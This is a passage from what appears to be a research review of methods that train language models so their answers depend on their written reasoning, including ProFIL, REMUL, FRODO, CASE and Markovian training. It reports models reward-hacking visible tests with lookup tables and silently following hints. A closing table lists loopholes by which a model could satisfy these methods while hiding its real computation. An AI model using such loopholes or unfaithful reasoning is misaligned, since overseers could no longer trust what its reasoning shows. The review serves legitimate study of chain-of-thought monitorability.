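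Here the current model does the scoring, so it could in principle develop a private code linking texts to answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for changing how the model gets from a given text to an output. It also drops the task reward and concentrates on the least informative texts.

They then tested dependence separately by sampling continuations from successive points in the reasoning and looking for passages that clearly shift the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's texts with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error, while the average text grew from 71 sentences to 115. On ethical judgements with a cue toward one answer, the share for a smaller model rose from 24% to 32%, but its texts more than doubled in length.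 Longer texts are more likely to contain an influential passage, and in both cases such passages became less frequent relative to the length of the text.

### Why the two studies of CIR disagree

Yu and colleagues found that a CIR reward led to more concrete reasoning at about the same accuracy. In a later study, Yu, Chen and colleagues found that it led to short, uninformative reasoning and lower accuracy. The accuracy results differ partly because the studies tested models on different tasks. The earlier study used the kinds of task the models had trained on. In the later study, Gemma scored 32.5% with the CIR reward and 34.5% without it on the tasks it had trained on, which is close to the earlier result. The large loss in accuracy appeared only on new tasks.

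The starting models probably explain much of the difference in the texts. Qwen2.5-3B could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and under outcome reward its text on many tasks shrank to a sentence or two with no working. With little left to cut, the easiest way to raise CIR was to add a calculation. Gemma had a limit of 4,096 tokens and wrote 1,331 on average before training, so it could raise its score by deleting text.

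The weight is a less likely cause, because both studies set it to 1. When Yu, Chen and colleagues gave CIR the same ranking and weight (0.3) as CRoS, accuracy on new tasks rose to 39.4%, still below the 41.8% for outcome reward. Unlike the later study, the earlier one also gave the bonus to wrong answers, but neither tested the effect of this.

The choice of training tasks mattered more, as the accuracy on new tasks shows.

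| Trained on | Outcome reward | CIR | Early answering | CRoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations and Survo | 41.8 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 46.8 |
| Survo only | 39.2 | 43.4 | 29.0 | 45.0 |
| Five kinds of game | 40.8 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 41.0 |

With Survo alone, the CIR reward beat outcome reward by four points, so the study's finding that the CIR reward harms accuracy doesn't hold in all of its own results. CIR and early answering reward nearly the same thing, yet they ended 14 points apart on Survo and almost level in the other two rows. A gap that large between such similar rewards suggests that chance in training strongly affects the results.

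The studies also judged success differently. Yu and colleagues reported that CIR and SR rose, while Yu, Chen and colleagues counted informative steps and didn't report the CIR of their CIR-trained model. That model's CIR may well have risen while its reasoning got worse.

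## Training that removes padding or forces the answer through the text

Rewards based on cutting or reordering the reasoning text are meant to measure and reinforce the answer's dependence on it, but a model can often raise its score without using its reasoning more. Other methods encourage this dependence indirectly. Some change which responses training reinforces, and others restrict the information a model can use when it answers, so that more of it has to come from the reasoning.

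### Withholding reward from padded responses

Reasoning models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) presents ProFIL, a method for training models not to do this.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers use early answering to label the padding in the starting model's responses. They cut each response after every step and tell the model to stop and answer. The commitment point is the first cut at which the forced answer is right, and every later step counts as padding. They then train a probe to predict these labels from the model's activations. On held-out responses, its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the task.

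During GRPO, the model in training writes the responses, and a frozen copy of the starting model processes them. The probe scores each step from the copy's activations. If a response's average score reaches a threshold, ProFIL sets that response's reward and advantage to 0. Since neither the copy nor the probe changes, the model can lower the score only by writing different text.

Suppose a group contains four responses, which are right and concise, right but padded, wrong and concise, and wrong and padded. Outcome reward gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, in that order. Under ProFIL the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73, 0, −0.58 and 0. Training therefore neither reinforces nor discourages the padded responses, even the wrong one, which outcome reward would have penalized. If all four responses are right and two are padded, ProFIL gives the concise ones an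 advantage of +1 each, whereas outcome reward alone gives all four an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

### Four domains, one clear result

Parekh and Goyal trained two R1 distillations. They used an 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and LiveCodeBench (programming problems), and a 7-billion-parameter model for MMLU-Redux and ToolUse, in which the model has to call the right software tool. The table compares ProFIL with ordinary GRPO. "Flagged" is the percentage of responses that the probe scores at 0.9 or higher, except on ToolUse, where it is the average percentage of planning blocks flagged in each response. Parekh and Goyal measured accuracy on the final models, which always chose the most likely token.

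| Task | Test items | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 0.6 | 0 | 77.8 | 83.0 | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 131 | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 | −4% |
| ToolUse | 68 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 | +5% |

The abstract reports that padding fell by 11% to 100%. The 100% refers to GSM8K, where the number of flagged responses fell from three out of 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux, it fell from eight to four, but a cutoff of 0.5 instead of 0.9 showed no difference. On ToolUse, the margins of error overlap. The clear result is on LiveCodeBench, where the flagged share fell from 0.267 to 0.076, or from 35 responses to 10.

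On that same benchmark, accuracy fell from 0.214 to 0.183, a loss of four problems. The study's main table instead lists the highest score during training, measured with randomly sampled answers, and that score rose from 0.30 to 0.37. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the conclusion about accuracy depends on which figure is used. It is also hard to attribute the gain on GSM8K to the filter, because so few responses were padded that it can have removed little, unless padding was much more common early in training. Each condition had only one training run, so chance may explain part of these differences.

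The main measure uses the same probe that shaped the training, so the researchers added judges without access to its scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of the ordinary model's LiveCodeBench responses faithful, compared with 73% of the ProFIL model's. Another judge compared pairs of responses and rated the ordinary model's as more padded in 71% of cases on GSM8K, 72% on ToolUse, 58% on MMLU-Redux and 57% on LiveCodeBench. The judges' ratings and the probe's scores both indicate that padding fell, but they differ on where it fell most. By the probe's measure, GSM8K responses already had almost no padding, and the largest drop was on LiveCodeBench, where the pairwise comparison showed the smallest difference.

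### Penalizing length instead

As a control, Parekh and Goyal tested a simpler way to remove padding, penalizing length. They trained a model on LiveCodeBench with a penalty of 0.000025 per character, or 0.3 for a 12,000-character response. Its responses were 8% shorter than the ordinary model's, but the flagged share rose to 0.374 (49 responses).

This shows that shorter text isn't necessarily less padded. The evidence that the penalty made padding worse is weaker, because the margins of error overlap and the pairwise judging showed practically no difference from the ordinary model (51%). The penalized model had the highest final accuracy of the three, at 0.229.

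A stronger penalty can remove reasoning that a model needs. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO lost 0.005 of its reward for every token. Over 50 steps, its average response to GSM8K problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The original responses were already short, so they had little padding to cut.

### When padding might be checking

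Text after the commitment point could still be useful, because the labels depend on the reference answer, which the model doesn't have. A model that has reached the right answer but isn't sure of it has reason to check, yet a check that confirms the answer counts as padding. A forced answer can also be right by chance, as a random guess is a quarter of the time on a four-option question. Everything after that point then counts as padding, even if the model is still working the problem out.

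ProFIL allows successful corrections. In one GSM8K response, the model first answered 1,200, then subtracted the reach of the dragon in the problem and got the correct answer, 200. The commitment point comes at the correction, so only the restatement after it counts as padding.

Other evidence suggests that little of what a model writes after its first answer corrects anything. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined this later text in DeepSeek-R1 and found only five wrong answers that the model corrected, all by changing the format. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, although checking should matter more on hard ones. But the later text raised accuracy slightly in their tests, so removing all of it would probably make answers slightly less accurate.

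On LiveCodeBench, the probe flagged 35 of the ordinary model's responses, but only 28 of the model's programs were correct, so at least seven flagged responses ended in a wrong program. Either the model found a correct solution and then replaced it with a wrong one, or the probe flagged text that wasn't padding.

### What remains after the padding is gone

Removing padding can raise CIR without giving the remaining reasoning more influence on the answer. Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 over four cuts, which gives a CIR of 0.09. Removing the last two stretches of text leaves 0.1, 0.9 and a CIR of 0.18. The score doubles because the average covers less text, although the part that moved the answer is the same.

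If a model knows the answer before it writes anything, as model B did in the Huhulian problem, the commitment point comes at the first step, and the ideal response under ProFIL would be a single decorative step. Parekh and Goyal note that forced answering shows when a right answer becomes available, not whether the visible reasoning caused it. They didn't alter the trained models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed, so there is no evidence that ProFIL makes the remaining reasoning influence the answer more.

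### Reasoning that other models can continue

Sivakumaran and colleagues did run such tests on their method, REMUL (Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners). REMUL rewards a model when listener models, given only part of its reasoning, reach the same answer. It then trains the model for correctness separately.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four benchmarks. The last two columns give scores from the early answering and inserted mistakes tests, where higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

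| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hints acknowledged (%) | Early answering | Inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Reward for right answers | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Reward for agreement | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

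Yu and colleagues found that, on many of their tasks, rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but less reliant on its reasoning. Rewarding agreement made it less accurate but more reliant. When they added the two rewards together, the correctness reward stopped improving during training, and reliance stayed at its starting level. Training on the two rewards separately recovered most of the gains in both accuracy and reliance.

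Rewarding the model for acknowledging hints produced by far the most acknowledgements but the lowest score for inserted mistakes. Training can therefore make a model disclose more while its answers rely less on its written reasoning.

The researchers say the last two scores are based on accuracy, so a less accurate model may score higher for that reason alone. This could explain part of the result for the agreement reward, but not for REMUL, which also raised accuracy. The gains are modest and depended on having several different listeners. With a single, randomly chosen listener, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 31.3% to 29.2%, and the share of hints acknowledged fell from 56.7% to 56.1%.

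A model could lead the listeners to its answer without relying on its reasoning. The listeners are given the question as well as the text, so on an easy question they may reach the same answer whatever the text contains. On a harder one, the model could state an answer in its first few lines, and the listeners could copy it. The early-answering scores suggest that stating the answer early didn't become the main strategy, since the trained model needed more of its text to answer.

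### An early attempt to make answers follow the text

REMUL trains the model that writes the reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRODO, which also trains the model that reads it. FRODO uses two small models, one to write the reasoning and another to read it with the question and give the answer. The writing model is trained to prefer correct reasoning over reasoning that is irrelevant or counterfactual (leading to a different answer).

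The second model learns from three losses. The first trains it to give the right answer after correct reasoning, and the second trains it to give the wrong answer after counterfactual reasoning. The third widens the gap between the right answer's score after correct reasoning and its score after counterfactual reasoning. Because the same question appears with two different answers, the model can't do well by using the question alone.

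A 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained with Paul and colleagues' method answered 82.1% of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 65.1% after ordinary training on reasoning and answers. On QuaRel, which asks about everyday physical relations, accuracy was 93.5% compared with 84.2%. Paul and colleagues measured the model's reliance on its reasoning by subtracting accuracy with counterfactual reasoning from accuracy with correct reasoning. The difference rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel. Some of the rise may simply reflect that a more accurate model's score has more room to fall.

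The same measure also differs between models with ordinary training. On GSM8K, counterfactual reasoning lowered the accuracy of the pretrained Llama-2-7B by 27.5 points but that of its chat version by only 1.4. Changing the question while keeping the reasoning lowered accuracy by 8.5 points for the pretrained model and 36.7 for the chat version. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from relying on their reasoning. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, however, with accuracy falling 57.8 points when the reasoning was altered and 16.6 when the question was. A model can also resist altered reasoning because it checks the steps. Paul and colleagues saw GPT-4 judge the planted steps incorrect and then write correct ones.

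FRODO's losses reward the model for following wrong reasoning, much like the reward for inserted mistakes, but they don't require the model to need the reasoning. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) retested FRODO on three newer models, and its results on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, distinguish following the reasoning from needing it. The table gives percentages before and after FRODO training.

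| Model | Filler changes the answer | Counterfactual reasoning changes the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 → 48.0 | 97.2 → 98.8 | 86.2 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0 → 7.4 | 90.4 → 98.6 | 91.8 → 87.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.4 → 30.0 | 85.6 → 97.8 | 72.8 → 73.0 |

After training, all three models almost always followed counterfactual reasoning. But when filler replaced the reasoning, two of them kept their answer more often than before, so they relied less on the reasoning to reach it, even though they followed it more closely when it was present.

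### Training against the direct route

In FRODO, the model that answers can still take its answer directly from the question, without using the reasoning text. Jia and colleagues define faithful reasoning as information flowing from the question through the text to the answer, and they try to weaken the direct route during training.

Their methods leave GRPO's responses, rewards and advantages unchanged. After scoring the responses, GRPO runs them through the model again to work out how to change its parameters, and the methods change only this step. The two masks in the table act on attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones.

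| Intervention | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer tokens can't draw on the question. |
| Gradient mask | They can, but training doesn't reinforce these connections. |
| CoT Gradient | Only the computation at the reasoning tokens directly shapes the parameter changes. |
| FACT | A small disturbance, chosen to do the most harm, distorts the model's representation of the question. |

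In the arithmetic experiment, each problem came with a hint, presented as a Stanford professor's guess, that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model increasingly followed the hint even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. With all four interventions, the hinted number appeared in the reasoning much more often. This measure can overstate how often the model acknowledges the hint, because when the hint is right, working out the answer independently produces the same number. Overall accuracy with most methods, including ordinary GRPO, levelled off near 75%, the score for always following the hint. CoT Gradient was clearly more accurate than the other methods when the hint was wrong.

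Jia and colleagues then changed the hint's value either in the question or in the reasoning and measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities. They combined the two as

score = (shift from reasoning − shift from question) / (shift from reasoning + shift from question)

Shifts of 3 and 1 would give a score of 0.5. A negative score means the question has more influence than the text. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary GRPO but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks. FACT helped less consistently. This is direct evidence that training moved influence from the question to the text. It doesn't show that the model calculates more in writing, since the model could copy the professor's number into its reasoning and then into its answer.

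The code experiment had a similar outcome. Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters were rewarded for repairing programs so that they passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected output for each of these tests. The 4-billion-parameter model eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, whichever method the researchers used. After ordinary GRPO, the reasoning was about debugging and almost never contained the table. With CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, the models still used the table, but it often appeared in the reasoning first. The gradient mask made no difference here, although it had worked on arithmetic.

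For the third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems, without hints, and added wrong hints only in testing. They left out the two masks, which need memory that grows with the square of the text's length, and compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary GRPO. Both models had the same accuracy without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Among responses that followed a wrong hint, explicit acknowledgement of it became rarer as ordinary GRPO training went on but held steady with CoT Gradient. The hint's value appeared in about 90% of CoT Gradient's reasoning texts. This is again weaker evidence of acknowledgement than it seems, because a model that follows a wrong hint gives the hint's value as its answer, and reasoning usually states the answer.

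### Hiding the question from the answer

All of these interventions apply only during training, so the finished model can read the question when it answers. CASE, a method from Wang and colleagues, keeps the question blocked during use. It first trains a model on answers that follow from counterfactual reasoning, on misleading questions paired with correct reasoning, and on reasoning with no question. When the trained model answers, its answer tokens can attend to the reasoning and any answer options, but not to the question.

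Most of the effect comes from the block. With Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, replacing the reasoning with filler changed 4.2% of the untrained model's answers, 7.8% after training alone, 61.0% with the block alone and 63.6% with both. Accuracy was between 92% and 95% in all four cases. The increase is largely mechanical, because when filler replaces the reasoning and the block hides the question, the model can see only the answer options. Random guessing among four options would change the answer about 75% of the time.

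The block is also incomplete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The model wrote the reasoning with access to the question, so its activations at the reasoning tokens can carry information that the text doesn't state, which could include the answer. On true-or-false questions, the researchers also had to leave the statement visible, and replacing the question changed Llama's answers more often after training than before (48.0% compared with 38.2%).

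Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, close this gap by removing the question entirely. The model reads the question and writes a short text. It then starts afresh with only that text and predicts the answer. The reward is

reward = ln p(right answer | trained model's text) − ln p'(right answer | original model's text)

where p comes from the model in training and p' from a frozen copy of the original. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 after the new text and 0.1 after the old one, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.8. A further penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's style.

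The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A comparison model had the same training but could see the question when answering. The last column shows how much more accuracy, in percentage points, the model that couldn't see the question lost than the comparison model when the researchers damaged both models' reasoning.

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden | Extra loss from damage |
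|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 5.3 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 25.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 4.4 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, and by 13 on MMLU. On the long sums, damaging the reasoning hurt the model that saw the question about as much as the one that didn't. Adding fifteen numbers is hard to do in one pass, so the model that saw the question already depended on its written sums. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, that model could often answer from the question alone, and hiding the question made a large difference to the effect of damaged reasoning. This fits other experiments, where models rely on their reasoning for hard calculations without special training.

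After training, Llama's text on the sums changed from general advice about addition to a list of running totals. Its text doesn't seem to be a private code, because its reasoning on GSM8K also helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, a much weaker model, predict the answers. The method can't teach every model to reason, though, as Qwen3-4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0 to 0.5% on the sums.

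Viteri and colleagues say that their method makes the text sufficient for the answer, but that the text need not mirror the model's internal computation. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a derivation to fit. On a multiple-choice question, a text that only names the right option would earn nearly the full reward.

The block also applies only once the answer begins, so model B still has access to the question while it reasons. Suppose someone plants 20% in its reasoning about the Huhulians and lets it continue. It can write 7.2% on the next line and copy that into its answer. The answer then depends entirely on the text, but not on the altered step.

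### Guarantees, costs and loopholes

| Method | What it guarantees | Accuracy | How a model could satisfy it without relying on its derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFIL | Nothing about reliance | Up 5 points on GSM8K, down 3 on LiveCodeBench | Write a short text around an answer it already has |
| REMUL | Nothing about reliance | Up about 2 points on average for Qwen3-14B | Write text that listeners can follow, or leave them to solve an easy question themselves |
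| FRODO | Nothing, since the question stays visible | Higher in the original study, 4 to 5 points lower in two of three newer models on ARC-Challenge | Follow reasoning when it is present but answer equally well without it |
| Information-flow training | Nothing after training ends | No loss on DAPO-Math with CoT Gradient | Copy a hint or a finished answer into the text |
| CASE | The answer can't draw directly on the hidden part of the question | Up 4.6 points on average, about level with the best competing methods | Carry the answer in the activations at the reasoning tokens |
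| Markovian training | The answer can draw on the question only through the written words | Down 3.6 points on average, 13 on MMLU | Choose the answer first and state it in the text |

Only the last two methods restrict the finished model, and their guarantees cover only the step from text to answer. They don't guarantee that the answer depends on the individual steps of the derivation. To test that, researchers would have to alter a step and let the model continue its reasoning with the question in view. None of these studies reports that test for a model with a blocked or hidden question.
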